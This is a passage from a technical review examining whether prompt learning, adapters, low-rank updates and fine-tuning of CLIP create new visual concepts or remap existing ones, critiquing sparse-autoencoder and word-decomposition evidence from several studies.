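Flowers102 is the clearest evidence of reuse. Accuracy on its base classes rises by almost 32 points, yet only about one latent per hundred classes moves in either direction. EuroSAT has a similar gain of about 30 points, but 4.1 latents per class become active, more than a third of the 11 in the table that are high after adaptation. DTD is in between, with 1.68 per class, and no other dataset exceeds 0.24 on base classes.

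The absolute counts may be about half their true values. EuroSAT has ten classes, five of them base classes, and an average count over five classes has to be a multiple of 0.2. The figures 6.9, 0.5 and 4.1 are not multiples of 0.2, but they are possible averages over ten classes. If Lim and colleagues divided the base-class totals by the number of all classes, the true numbers are about twice as large. The proportions within each dataset would stay the same.

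If new concepts were driving the gains, datasets with larger gains should tend to have more newly active latents. The relationship is very weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.12 between relative gain and the low-to-high count on base classes (this report's calculation from the table, with tied values sharing a rank). Relative gain makes improvements look larger on datasets where CLIP was already accurate, such as Caltech101, where a 66% gain is fewer than five points. Measuring the gain in points instead raises the correlation to about 0.30. With only eleven datasets, a correlation would need to be about 0.6 to be unlikely by chance, so these figures don't rule out a moderate relationship, but large gains clearly don't require many newly active latents.

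### The argument for remapping

Lim and colleagues combine these results into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. PatchSAE describes MaPLe's activations as well as CLIP's, although it was only ever fitted to CLIP's.
2. Much the same latents are most active for a class before and after adaptation.
3. MaPLe classifies images better than CLIP does when both can use only those latents.
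4. The gain therefore comes mostly from new connections between existing concepts and the classes.

Each of the premises has some support, but the conclusion is more specific than they allow.

### Whether CLIP's dictionary fits MaPLe

The low-to-high column can miss new concepts, as can any test that uses a fixed dictionary. If MaPLe learned a new direction for irrigated fields, PatchSAE could leave it out of its reconstruction or spread it over several existing latents, and the count could stay at zero.

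To answer this objection, Lim and colleagues trained another autoencoder on activations from MaPLe adapted to ImageNet. They repeated the masking experiment with all four combinations of the two models (CLIP and MaPLe) and their autoencoders. The results were consistent whichever autoencoder they used.

This is a sensible check, but Lim and colleagues ran it only for ImageNet, where they were least likely to find a problem because PatchSAE was trained on ImageNet images and MaPLe's prompts for ImageNet add just 0.12 newly active latents per class. EuroSAT most needed a second autoencoder. The check also compared overall statistics and masking results rather than individual latents, so it could have missed a small number of new ones. They don't report the FVU of PatchSAE on MaPLe's activations, which would have measured fit more directly.

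There is independent evidence that prompts change little in how the image encoder extracts information. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Multi-modal Prompts of the Pre-trained Vision-Language Model*, studied the same CLIP model with learned prompts in both encoders, but without a sparse autoencoder. They started from the attention step. Without prompts, a token xᵢ becomes

xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

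where aᵢⱼ is the attention it pays to token j. With prompts pₖ, it becomes

xᵢ + Σⱼ a′ᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σₖ a′ᵢₖ pₖ

So prompts could help in two ways. They could change how much attention the image's own tokens receive, for example by making the class token attend mainly to the main object. Or they could help through the last term, which adds nearly the same learned information to every image in the dataset.

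Ma and colleagues found mostly the second. They looked at images that CLIP got wrong and the prompted model got right, and estimated how much each token contributed to matching the image with its text. The relative contributions of the patches hardly changed, while the prompts contributed a lot. The patches also attended to one another over much the same typical distance, and their attention was about as concentrated as before.

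They then dropped the prompts and added a learned vector to all tokens after every layer of both encoders. With 16 training images per class, this reached 79.5% accuracy, against 76.9% for MaPLe. A vector that is the same for every image can't by itself distinguish one image from another, so this result fits well with the reuse of existing concepts. It isn't proof, because a constant shift can change what later layers compute from the image. The learned vectors also changed the text encoder, so the 79.5% doesn't measure the effect of changing the image encoder alone.

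### How strongly the latents fire

The evidence that the same latents still rank highest comes from counts, which have the same limitation as feature overlap. If a latent's activation rises from 0.25 to 2.5 on every patch, its count doesn't change, but a rise from 0.19 to 0.21 on every patch takes the count from zero to the maximum.

In their conference talk, Lim and colleagues also reported correlations between the two models' latent activations. The correlation was 0.99 for king proteas, a class in Flowers102, and 0.82 for herbaceous vegetation in EuroSAT. These correlations use the whole range of counts, so they don't depend on the two cut-offs. But because they compare counts, they don't show changes in how strongly the latents activate either.

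A change in the class token could also matter a great deal to the prediction yet barely show in the table. The image embedding comes from this token alone, but it is only one of the 197 tokens counted for each image. If MaPLe switched on a latent in the class token for every image of a class and changed nothing else, that latent's count would rise by one per image, while a latent that covers half the picture has a count of about a hundred.

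The cut-offs also miss some movement, because a latent that falls from the top 50 to somewhere between the two cut-offs belongs to none of the three groups. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, used a similar grouping to study how CoOp changes class vectors. They warn that crossing a rank threshold doesn't by itself mean that a model has suppressed or acquired a concept. The same warning applies to the image encoder. Something may have changed for Flowers102 even though its columns are nearly empty, and the 4.1 for EuroSAT may not reflect anything new.

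The overlap is still good evidence against wholesale replacement. If prompts had replaced the concepts CLIP uses for flowers with different ones, the counts would almost certainly have changed. But the results are weak evidence that the strengths stayed the same, which remapping in the strict sense requires.

### What the same latents do in each model

With the same number of latents on, MaPLe consistently classified images better than CLIP. This held whether Lim and colleagues used CLIP or MaPLe to select the top latents for each class. In individual cases from Flowers102 and EuroSAT, the two models activated similar latents on images of the same class. Those latents seemed to represent relevant visual features, but only MaPLe used them to classify the images correctly. In some further examples, it did so with just two latents on.

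This is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it tests predictions and not just activations. But the masks fix which latents each model can use, and apparently not how strongly those latents activate. In the fire truck example, moving the embedding from (3, 1) to (2, 2) corrected the prediction without any change to the class vectors. If the masks kept only the red paint and ladder latents on in both models, the prediction would improve with the same latents, as Lim and colleagues found, but the whole gain would come from reweighting.

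A further experiment could separate the two explanations by reconstructing activations from the latent strengths that CLIP produces on an image, then passing them through MaPLe's last layer to its class vectors. If accuracy stayed near MaPLe's level, the gain would come from what happens after layer 11, whereas a fall to CLIP's level would mean it came from the latent strengths. Lim and colleagues let one model choose the latents and the other classify the image, but this changes only which latents stay on.

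### Image encoder or text encoder

Even if the latents' strengths did stay the same, it would still be unclear where the mapping changes. MaPLe's text prompts change the class vectors, but its image prompts could also change what happens after layer 11, because the class token can still attend to their tokens at layer 12.

The experiments that swap the classification model don't separate these possibilities, because Lim and colleagues swapped the image and text encoders together. Scoring CLIP's image embeddings against MaPLe's class vectors, and MaPLe's image embeddings against CLIP's class vectors, would have been more informative.

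Khattak and colleagues provide a partial substitute. When developing MaPLe, they trained versions with prompts in only one encoder and averaged the results over the same eleven datasets. Accuracy on base classes was 69.34% for CLIP and 82.28% for MaPLe, a gain of 12.9 points. Prompts in the text encoder alone achieved 96% of that gain (81.72% accuracy), and prompts in the image encoder alone achieved 84% (80.24% accuracy).

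The gain from text prompts alone must come from remapping, as with CoOp, while the gain from image prompts alone must come through the image embedding. The two percentages add up to far more than 100%, so either set of prompts alone can produce much of the same gain. The percentages don't measure how much each set contributes when MaPLe trains both together.

The high figure for text prompts makes Lim and colleagues' conclusion more plausible, since most of the gain is available without changing the image's latents. Ma and colleagues found an even smaller difference in their own comparison, with 76.6% for CoOp and 76.9% for MaPLe. But these results also make MaPLe a rather weak test of whether adaptation creates visual concepts, because it can get nearly all of its gain by moving the class vectors and so has little need to learn new concepts.

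### Classes the prompts never saw

Lim and colleagues report that MaPLe improves accuracy by an average of about 12.5 points on base classes but only 0.1 points on novel classes. Novel-class accuracy falls on four of the eleven datasets: StanfordCars, OxfordPets, EuroSAT and Flowers102.

Changes in accuracy don't track the number of newly active latents. On StanfordCars' novel classes, only 0.16 latents per class become newly active, but accuracy falls by almost six points. On EuroSAT's novel classes, 2.3 latents per class become newly active and accuracy falls by more than six points, while on DTD's, 2.02 become newly active and accuracy rises by about two. Adaptation can therefore reduce accuracy even when almost no latents become newly active, and newly active latents don't necessarily improve it.

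These accuracy figures are open to question because Lim and colleagues used the released prompts but got results well below the published ones. On EuroSAT's base classes, they measured 73.07% for MaPLe, whereas Khattak and colleagues reported 94.07%. On the novel classes, Khattak and colleagues reported that MaPLe improved on CLIP, from 64.05% to 73.23%, but Lim and colleagues found that it did worse than CLIP. Lim and colleagues also measured a lower accuracy for CLIP itself, perhaps because they used templates designed for ImageNet, while Khattak and colleagues wrote prompts specifically for each dataset. That wouldn't explain the shortfall for MaPLe, which learns its own prompts. The loss on EuroSAT's novel classes may therefore reflect how Lim and colleagues ran the model, and the size of the gains in the table is also uncertain.

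### The EuroSAT exception

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that EuroSAT doesn't fit the general pattern. They examined herbaceous vegetation, one of the classes that improved. They report that its accuracy rose from 42.61% to 73.07%, but this is probably a slip, since those are the figures for all the base classes. The latents that stayed highly active were generally related to the task, such as one for pictures taken from an aeroplane. The newly active latents were specific to the class, and those that dropped out seemed irrelevant to it.

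Lim and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that adaptation can activate additional latents related to a class, and say that whether adaptation improves perception needs further study. In their talk, they made a stronger claim, presenting the same class as a case in which adaptation introduces new concepts.

That description is too strong for the evidence. The newly active latents belong to a dictionary trained on CLIP, so CLIP already used their directions for ImageNet images. At most, the evidence shows that these latents didn't fire often on the satellite images before adaptation. MaPLe may have only reweighted differences that CLIP already represented, but too weakly to pass the threshold of 0.2. Or it may have put new information about vegetation into an existing direction, which would make the concept new.

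A linear probe could help decide between these. If a weighted sum of CLIP's own layer-11 activations can detect herbaceous vegetation as well as the newly active latents do, the information was already there. Comparing the newly active latents across classes would also help, because the learned offset that Ma and colleagues describe could push a latent above the threshold on every satellite image. The latent would then count as newly active in all the classes without helping to tell them apart. Lim and colleagues found that the latents are class-specific, which counts against this explanation, but their finding is based on looking at examples.

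Lim and colleagues chose a prompt method because it leaves the model's weights intact, which let them use one autoencoder for both the base and adapted models. They left full fine-tuning to future work. Sharing an autoencoder doesn't work after full fine-tuning, where Morelli and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on the base model had an FVU of 1.28. It can also fail after low-rank updates. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the base model's autoencoder becomes unreliable for these models as the images become less like ImageNet.

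## Adaptation that changes only the class side: text prompts and adapters

CoOp leaves the image embedding unchanged and moves only the class vectors. If Δwᵢ is the change in the vector for class i, the change in that class's score is

Δsᵢ = f · Δwᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼ (dⱼ · Δwᵢ) + b · Δwᵢ + e · Δwᵢ

Everything that Δwᵢ multiplies was already in the base model's embedding, so any accuracy CoOp gains must come from remapping. The gain doesn't have to come through the dictionary's latents, because a class vector can also use the residual e, which the latents leave out.

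Zhou and colleagues found that a linear probe was about as good as CoOp on EuroSAT and DTD, the datasets where CoOp improved most on zero-shot CLIP. The frozen embedding therefore already separated these classes fairly well, but the original class vectors did not match that separation well. On ImageNet, with 16 images for each of 1,000 classes, the probe did 2.3 points worse than zero-shot CLIP, while CoOp did 4.8 points better. Adding a learned bias to the text encoder's output improved accuracy by 2.75 points without a learned prompt.

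Lim and colleagues found that MaPLe left most image latents stable, but CoOp cannot change them at all because it adapts only the text prompts. The remaining question is what the new class vectors contain.

### Reading a class vector in words

Looking up the word closest to each vector in a learned prompt reveals little about why the prompt works. Zhou and colleagues found a few relevant words this way, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for OxfordPets, but the words made little sense together. When training started from "a photo of a", the closest words afterwards were mostly still those four, so the lookup missed whatever had improved the model. For language models, *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing learned prompt vectors with their closest tokens produces gibberish and loses the whole gain in performance.

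Kamiya and colleagues instead decompose the class vector that the text encoder produces from the prompt, because that vector determines the score. Their method, PromptSpLiCE, builds on SpLiCE. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) developed SpLiCE to express CLIP embeddings as sparse combinations of words.

The dictionary consists of CLIP's embeddings of the 10,000 most frequent words in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. CLIP's text embeddings all have a large component in common, which would swamp the differences between them. Kamiya and colleagues therefore subtract the average word embedding from each word and from the class vector, then scale the results to length one. They look for weights aⱼ ≥ 0 that minimise

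½‖Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ − z‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

where cⱼ is the direction of word j and z is the class vector after this preparation. This is a nonnegative Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Fitting the class vector before and after training with the same words gives two lists to compare.

They applied it to CoOp on the same eleven datasets, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 16 training images per class. Accuracy rose on every dataset, by as much as 60.3 points on EuroSAT. (Zhou and colleagues reported a gain of just over 45 points there, probably in part because they compared CoOp with a handwritten prompt that mentioned satellite photos, whereas Kamiya and colleagues compared it with "a photo of a".)

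The word lists changed a great deal. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words for a class were still in the top ten after training. Another 6.8 fell below rank 100, and the same number rose from below rank 100 into the top ten. EuroSAT kept the fewest top-ten words, at 0.3 per class, and OxfordPets kept the most, at 3.1.

For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land" class, the highly ranked words included "farmland" and "crops" before training, and "defend" and "baseman" afterwards. Other lists changed less completely. For the StanfordCars class "2012 FIAT 500 Convertible", "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, while "poles" and "typewriter" rose.

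Datasets whose word weights changed more also tended to gain more accuracy. Kamiya and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found a correlation of 0.64 with the accuracy gain across eleven datasets (p = 0.035). They call this exploratory because the sample is small and EuroSAT is an extreme case that could have a large effect on the result. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't be evidence of new concepts, because when the starting class vectors fit the images badly, training has to move them further and also has more accuracy to gain.

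### Why words unlike the prompt can matter most

Kamiya and colleagues give a geometric reason why the words that gain most may be quite unlike the original prompt. If aᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in class i's vector, the training loss changes with that weight at the rate

∂L/∂aᵢⱼ = (pᵢ − tᵢ)/(τ‖uᵢ‖) × [f · cⱼ − sᵢ (wᵢ · cⱼ)]

The image embedding f and the class vector wᵢ both have length one, and sᵢ is their cosine similarity. The vector uᵢ is the class vector before it is scaled to length one, pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and tᵢ is 1 if class i is correct and 0 if not.

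The fraction is the same for every word, so the bracket determines which words matter. It measures how well a word's vector matches the image after removing the part that points along the current class vector. Adding that part would change only the class vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores.

Suppose the class vector is (1, 0) and the image is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. For a word with the same direction as the class vector, the bracket is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. For a word with the same direction as the image, it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. For a word at (0, 1), it is 0.8. This last word is the most useful because it adds what the class vector lacks, even though the second word describes the image better.

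This explains why "farmland" doesn't need to rise for a class vector that already points towards farmland, but not why it falls out of the top 100. Competition between classes may be the reason, since EuroSAT also has a class for permanent crop land, and "farmland" would draw both class vectors towards the same images.

The formula also treats the word weights as if training adjusted them directly. CoOp trains prompt vectors shared by all the classes, and the word weights are fitted afterwards. Kamiya and colleagues therefore present the formula as an intuition, and it can't predict which words' weights will rise.

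### Whether the prompts acquire new concepts

When "baseman" enters the description of a crop field, the class vector has at most started to use visual concepts that it previously ignored. That would be remapping rather than the creation of new concepts, and the word lists are weak evidence even for remapping.

One problem is that similar words can replace one another. The dictionary has 10,000 words in a space of 1,024 dimensions, which means many combinations of words give nearly the same vector. If two words point in almost the same direction, a small movement of the class vector can shift all the weight from one to the other. For the flower class "moon orchid", "orchids" stayed highly ranked while "orchid" fell. For the texture class "lined", "lines" stayed and "lined" fell. These changes are very unlikely to reflect a change of concept.

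Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that some of the turnover may come from the decomposition, but they don't measure how much. A simple control would be to compare the word lists for "a photo of a" and "a centered satellite photo of", since switching the prompt changes the class vectors without any training.

The top ten words are also a small part of the description. At the setting used for these lists, a learned class vector needed about 450 words to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. Some of that similarity comes from the average word embedding, which the method adds back before the comparison. Kamiya and colleagues didn't measure how much of the vector the top ten words account for, or report how accurately CLIP classifies images with the reconstructed vectors.

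They ran no intervention either. One could remove the "baseman" direction from the class vector and check whether accuracy falls. It might not, because the prediction depends only on differences between class vectors:

sᵢ − sₖ = f · (wᵢ − wₖ)

If CoOp's shared prompt added the same "baseman" component to all ten EuroSAT class vectors, that component would cancel out when the classes are compared. Decomposing the differences between class vectors would exclude it.

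Finally, the useful direction may have no verbal meaning. PromptSpLiCE has to describe every direction with words from its list, much as the rotated fire truck came out as snow and ladder. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that CoOp's vectors encode meanings beyond the existing vocabulary. Similarly, *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found that what a learned prompt did in a language model had little to do with the words closest to it. PromptSpLiCE's word list may also be part of the problem for EuroSAT, since it comes from general web captions and has few terms for satellite images.

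Some evidence suggests that words can capture part of what is learned in prompt training. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes training one to three prompt tokens for Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images in text, to detect objects in specialised images. The learned tokens scored 14.2 on a 100-point detection measure, compared with 11.3 for handwritten instructions. The researchers then had the model describe the objects it was detecting and turned its answers into an ordinary text prompt. This prompt scored 12.5, matching the best method for searching over text prompts. It kept roughly 40% of the learned tokens' gain over handwritten instructions, though some of that may have come from the training images the model was describing.

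For CoOp, the safest conclusion seems to be that the class vectors move far, often in directions that common words describe badly. The words that rise are therefore not a reliable list of what the classifier has learned to detect.

### Adapters that transform the embedding

CLIP-Adapter changes the image embedding, but only after the encoder has finished. In the ResNet-50 version, its small network has 256 hidden units. Unit k has the activation rₖ = ReLU(uₖ · f) and adds a learned vector vₖ in proportion to it. Leaving out the division by the new embedding's length, which doesn't affect which class wins, the score is

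sᵢ = (1 − α) f · wᵢ + α Σₖ rₖ (vₖ · wᵢ)

The first term is CLIP's own score, scaled down. In the second, each hidden unit counts for or against each class.

The result, measured on the new embedding, can be reweighting, rotation or both. The adapter can't add information about the image, so the red pickup and the fire truck would remain indistinguishable, because CLIP placed both at (3, 1).

The adapter can, however, make information linearly readable that wasn't before, such as whether exactly one of two properties is present. If x and y mark the properties as present (1) or absent (0), one hidden unit can compute ReLU(x − y) and another ReLU(y − x), and their sum is 1 only when exactly one property is present. By the linear standard, the adapter has created a new concept.

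Gao and colleagues found that the best value of α was between 0.6 and 0.8 for specialised datasets such as EuroSAT and DTD, but around 0.2 for general ones such as ImageNet. The adapter raised accuracy from 40.72% to 66.06% on DTD at α = 0.6, but only from 60.46% to 61.33% on ImageNet at α = 0.2. They interpret a high α as a sign that a dataset requires more new knowledge. That is plausible if "knowledge" includes new connections between features and classes, but α doesn't measure new concepts. It also doesn't measure the adapter's influence very well, because training also sets the size of the vectors vₖ, and a small α with large vectors can have the same effect as a large α with small ones.

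Applying the adapter to the class vectors instead is pure remapping. On the four datasets compared, this greatly improved on zero-shot CLIP and did almost as well as adapting the image embedding. Using both adapters was no better than adapting the image embedding alone. Much of the gain therefore seems to be available without changing the image embedding.

### Adapters that store examples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, did away with training. Their method stores the embedding fₙ of each labelled training image in a cache and compares new images with it:

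sᵢ = f · wᵢ + α Σₙ exp(−β(1 − f · fₙ)) Lₙᵢ

Lₙᵢ is 1 if stored image n belongs to class i and 0 otherwise. With β = 5, a stored image with a similarity of 0.9 to the new image adds 0.61α to its class's score, while one with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.14α.

The influence of the latents on the classes changes, while the image embedding and the class vectors stay the same. When β is small, the exponential is close to 1 − β + β(f · fₙ). If each class also has the same number of images, the cache performs ordinary remapping, with the same effect as adding αβ times the sum of a class's stored embeddings to its class vector.

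When β is larger, the latents no longer act separately. The similarity f · fₙ is a sum over latents, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so how much a ladder counts towards "fire truck" depends on how much red paint is in the picture. Like CLIP-Adapter, the cache can respond to combinations of latents that a single class vector can't detect, but it can use only information already in the embedding.

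Tip-Adapter-F, a trained version, adjusts the stored embeddings, so they may no longer correspond to any real photograph. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, accuracy was 60.33% for zero-shot CLIP, 62.03% for Tip-Adapter, 62.95% for CoOp, 63.59% for CLIP-Adapter and 65.51% for Tip-Adapter-F. Zhang and colleagues show that CLIP-Adapter can be written in much the same form as Tip-Adapter, with learned vectors in place of the stored embeddings. The two designs differ mainly in their starting point, their number of hidden units and the function that turns similarities into activations.

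Later methods refine the correction. Bendou, Ouasfi and colleagues (2025), in *ProKeR*, show that Tip-Adapter's cache is close to a classical statistical estimator that takes a local average of the labels, giving nearby examples more weight. Their replacement fits CLIP's errors on the stored images instead of the labels themselves. It adds Σₙ k(f, fₙ)γₙ to CLIP's scores, where k is a similarity function and

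γ = (I + K/λ)⁻¹ (L − S)

K contains the similarities between stored images, L contains their labels, and S contains CLIP's scores for them. The inverse accounts for similarities among the stored images, so near-duplicates share a correction instead of each contributing a full one. Accuracy was on average 3.94 points higher than with earlier training-free methods. The correction is again a nonlinear remapping based on the final embedding.

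*LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) differs because it also uses earlier layers. It fits separate corrections to the final embedding and to the patch tokens after layers 4, 8 and 12 of ViT-B/16, then combines them using weights chosen on labelled validation images. If the fire truck and the red pickup have the same final embedding but different patch tokens at layer 4, LAMP can tell them apart using information that is new to the classifier but was already in the frozen encoder.

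The extra layers raised average accuracy over the final embedding alone by 1.14 points on ViT-B/16 and 1.59 points on ResNet-50. So the final embedding seems to lose a little useful information, or at least to make it harder to learn from a few examples. *LE-GDA* (2026) also uses frozen intermediate layers for training-free adaptation. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach, training probes on frozen encoders and treating each class name as one more weighted training example.

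No published study appears to have used a sparse autoencoder or a dictionary of words to examine CLIP-Adapter, Tip-Adapter or these successors, though it would be fairly easy to do. Each hidden unit of CLIP-Adapter responds to one direction in the embedding space, and the dot products of that direction with the dictionary directions would show which latents activate the unit. For Tip-Adapter, decomposing f · fₙ would show which latents made a new image resemble a stored one.

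### Adapting CLIP after it has unlearned the classes

If class-side methods depend on what CLIP has already learned, they should fail when that learning is removed. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tested this by shrinking the weights that mattered much more for one dataset's classes than for those of other datasets. CLIP then recognised very few images from the target dataset, while its accuracy on unrelated datasets fell by about three points or less. They repeated this for seven datasets and adapted each damaged model with 1 to 16 images per class.

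CoOp's average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. CLIP-Adapter reached only 4.4%, and TaskRes, which adds a learned vector directly to each class vector, reached 9.4%. Kravets and colleagues left out training-free adapters because they consider such adapters unable to add new knowledge.

These results fit the idea that class-side methods reuse existing concepts, but they don't rule out other explanations. Low-rank updates, which can change the encoder, fell almost as far, from 74.9% to 19.2%. The unlearning may also have damaged the text encoder, which CoOp needs to turn its prompts into class vectors. SEPRES, Kravets and colleagues' own method, combines learned prompts with a trainable addition to the class vectors and still reached 56%, so much of the relevant visual information may have survived. A linear probe on the damaged model's image embeddings would have tested this directly, but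 it wasn't among the 13 methods they compared with SEPRES.

Another check on the unlearning used CLIP models trained from scratch on ImageNet with all the dogs, birds or vehicles left out. CoOp reached 2–4% on the missing classes, similar to the 4–6% it reached on classes that a model had seen and then unlearned. SEPRES reached 10–20% on classes the model had never seen, but 17–35% on unlearned classes. Unlearning therefore seems to have left behind some information that a flexible enough method could still use.

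## Low-rank and full fine-tuning: when the original dictionary stops fitting

Low-rank updates and full fine-tuning change the weights that produce CLIP's activations, so a dictionary trained on the base model may fit the adapted model badly. Two studies from 2026 found that this happens, sometimes severely. But a poor fit is weak evidence that adaptation has destroyed old concepts or created new ones.

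### Low-rank updates on unfamiliar images

*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* compares three set-ups. The first is base CLIP with a generic autoencoder trained on its activations. The second applies the same autoencoder to CLIP after a low-rank update. The third uses the updated model with an autoencoder matched to the new domain and trained on that model's activations.

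The generic autoencoder became less reliable for the updated model as the target images became less like ImageNet. Classification accuracy fell when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations. Reconstruction error, sparsity, latent use and class selectivity (how well latents separate one class from another) also got worse.

Comparing the first two set-ups on the same images isolates the effect of the update, since only the model differs. The decline across domains is harder to interpret, because an autoencoder trained on ImageNet would probably reconstruct tissue samples badly even in base CLIP. Comparing the generic autoencoder with the matched one doesn't show how much this matters, since they differ in both their training images and the model that produced the activations. It would help to add a fourth set-up that pairs base CLIP with an autoencoder trained on base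 CLIP's activations for the target domain. If that autoencoder also reconstructed the updated model's activations well, the generic one must have failed mainly because of its training images.

Retraining the autoencoder on the updated model recovered much of the lost fidelity. The updated activations therefore still break down fairly well into a few active latents per image. But retraining should work after either a rotation or the creation of new concepts, so the recovery doesn't distinguish between them.

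It would also not be safe to match the two dictionaries and call the unmatched latents new. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, a latent from one run reappeared in only about 75% of the others on average.

The LoRA study also introduces a Domain-Aware Monosemanticity Score (DAMS), which penalises latents that fire broadly. This corrects a problem with the score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, under which a latent does well if the images that most activate it look alike. Nearly all the images in a satellite dataset look alike, so a latent that fires on every one of them could score well without helping to tell a river from a forest.

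This makes DAMS a better guide to which latents are useful in a domain, but a less reliable measure of whether a latent has a single meaning. For example, "seen from above" is a valid concept, but a latent for it would fire on every image in the satellite dataset. A low DAMS could therefore mean either that the latent mixes several concepts or that every image has the property it detects.

*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence that low-rank updates can make new information available. It adapts DINOv3, a vision model pretrained on ordinary images, to find targets in sonar images. A linear probe on the frozen model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.300 (1 is perfect), worse than a small network trained from scratch. Adding low-rank updates raised this to 0.679.

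The update seems to have made information linearly readable that wasn't linearly readable in the frozen model's features. But the frozen features still scored far above random guessing, which would score about 0.006 because only 431 of the 67,083 test images contained targets. The paper's conclusion that features learned from optical images don't transfer to sonar is therefore too strong. The missing information may also have been readable at an earlier layer of the frozen model, in which case the update moved it rather than creating it.

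In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling asked whether low-rank updates to language models create new directions for distinguishing word senses or reshape existing ones. They found new directions in the middle layers, at the token positions that mattered for the task. A new direction can still carry old information, as in the rotated fire truck example, but the result is at least a reason not to assume that a small update only reuses what the model already has.

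### Full fine-tuning on ImageNet

Morelli and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by using ImageNet throughout. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, 16 active at a time, on CLIP ViT-B/16's final embeddings of the ImageNet training images. They then fine-tuned the image encoder and a linear classifier on those images for ten epochs, or about 400,000 update steps, and applied the original autoencoder to the fine-tuned model's embeddings of ImageNet test images. Since the autoencoder was trained on the same kind of images, a worse fit must come from the change in the model.

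They examined two gentler methods as well. One was WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced to stop fine-tuned models from losing accuracy on unusual images. It takes a weighted average of the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no reason to choose another value. Averaging the weights of two deep networks usually gives a model no better than an untrained one. Averaging probably works here because one network started from the other, so accuracy stays high all along the line between their weights.

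The other method adds a penalty λ‖Δf‖² to the training loss, where Δf is the change in an image's embedding. All the encoder's weights can still change, but the penalty discourages changes that move the embeddings far.

The last two columns of the results table convert the overlap into an approximate number of shared latents out of 16, under two possible definitions.

| Model | CKA with base | FVU | Feature overlap | Shared latents, if divided by all active in either model | Shared latents, if divided by 16 |
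|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 12.8 | 10.7 |

After standard fine-tuning, the original dictionary no longer fit the model's embeddings. Its FVU was 1.28, so its reconstructions were worse than using the average embedding for every image. Morelli and colleagues describe this as worse than predicting a vector of zeros, but that doesn't follow from their definition. For example, if the average embedding's squared length equalled the variance, predicting zeros would give an FVU of 2.

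Language models can show a similar effect. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied a base model's autoencoder to the model before and after fine-tuning and found that the latents diverged significantly. Which latents changed depended on the task and the layer.

### Did fine-tuning erase 80% of the concepts?

Morelli and colleagues interpret the overlap of 0.19 as the erasure of about 80% of CLIP's semantic concepts. There are several problems with this.

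The number of surviving latents depends on what the overlap is divided by. The paper's main text describes the overlap as the share of the base model's latents that survive, which would mean about 3 of 16. The appendix instead divides the shared latents by "the number of overall active features", which most naturally means all the latents active in either model. On that reading, about 5 of the original 16 survive on a typical image, and the other 69% drop out.

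More importantly, the overlap compares the two models one image at a time. A latent that stops firing on a photograph of a schooner may still fire on other boats, so all 2,048 latents could remain in use even if the overlap on each image were low. Finding erased latents would require looking for those that no longer fire on any image, and even those may have stopped firing only because they point in the wrong direction for the new embeddings.

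The L2 row suggests that the overlap is also very sensitive to small changes. The geometry there is almost unchanged, with a CKA of 1.00, and the dictionary fits nearly as well as before, but the overlap is only 0.67, meaning that 3 to 5 of the 16 active latents on a typical image have changed.

Some of these changes are probably real. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 82.8% with the L2 penalty, and changes in low-variance directions barely affect CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a direction's effect on the score grows with the square of its variance.

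But part of the turnover may come from the Top-16 rule. Morelli and colleagues report an entropy of 2.63 for base CLIP's latents, where a higher value means activation is spread more evenly. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum for 16 latents is 2.77, so the 16 active latents are fairly similar in strength, and others just below the cut-off could probably replace the weakest easily.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) documents this problem in language models. Rewording a text without changing its meaning makes some Top-K latents drop out, especially rare ones, and how close a latent is to the cut-off predicts whether it will. A similar check for CLIP would crop each photograph slightly and measure the overlap between the original and cropped versions within the base model. An overlap of 0.67 would be a modest change if harmless crops gave 0.8, but a substantial one if they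 gave 0.98.

None of this accounts for the 0.19, which is far below the figure for the L2 penalty. Still, the replacement is not complete. The two models share 3 to 5 latents per image, but would share only 0.125 if all 2,048 latents fired equally often and independently in the two models. The actual chance level is probably higher, because some latents fire on a large share of images. Comparing the base model's latents on one photograph with the fine-tuned model's on another would measure that level.

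### Rotation, shift and stretching

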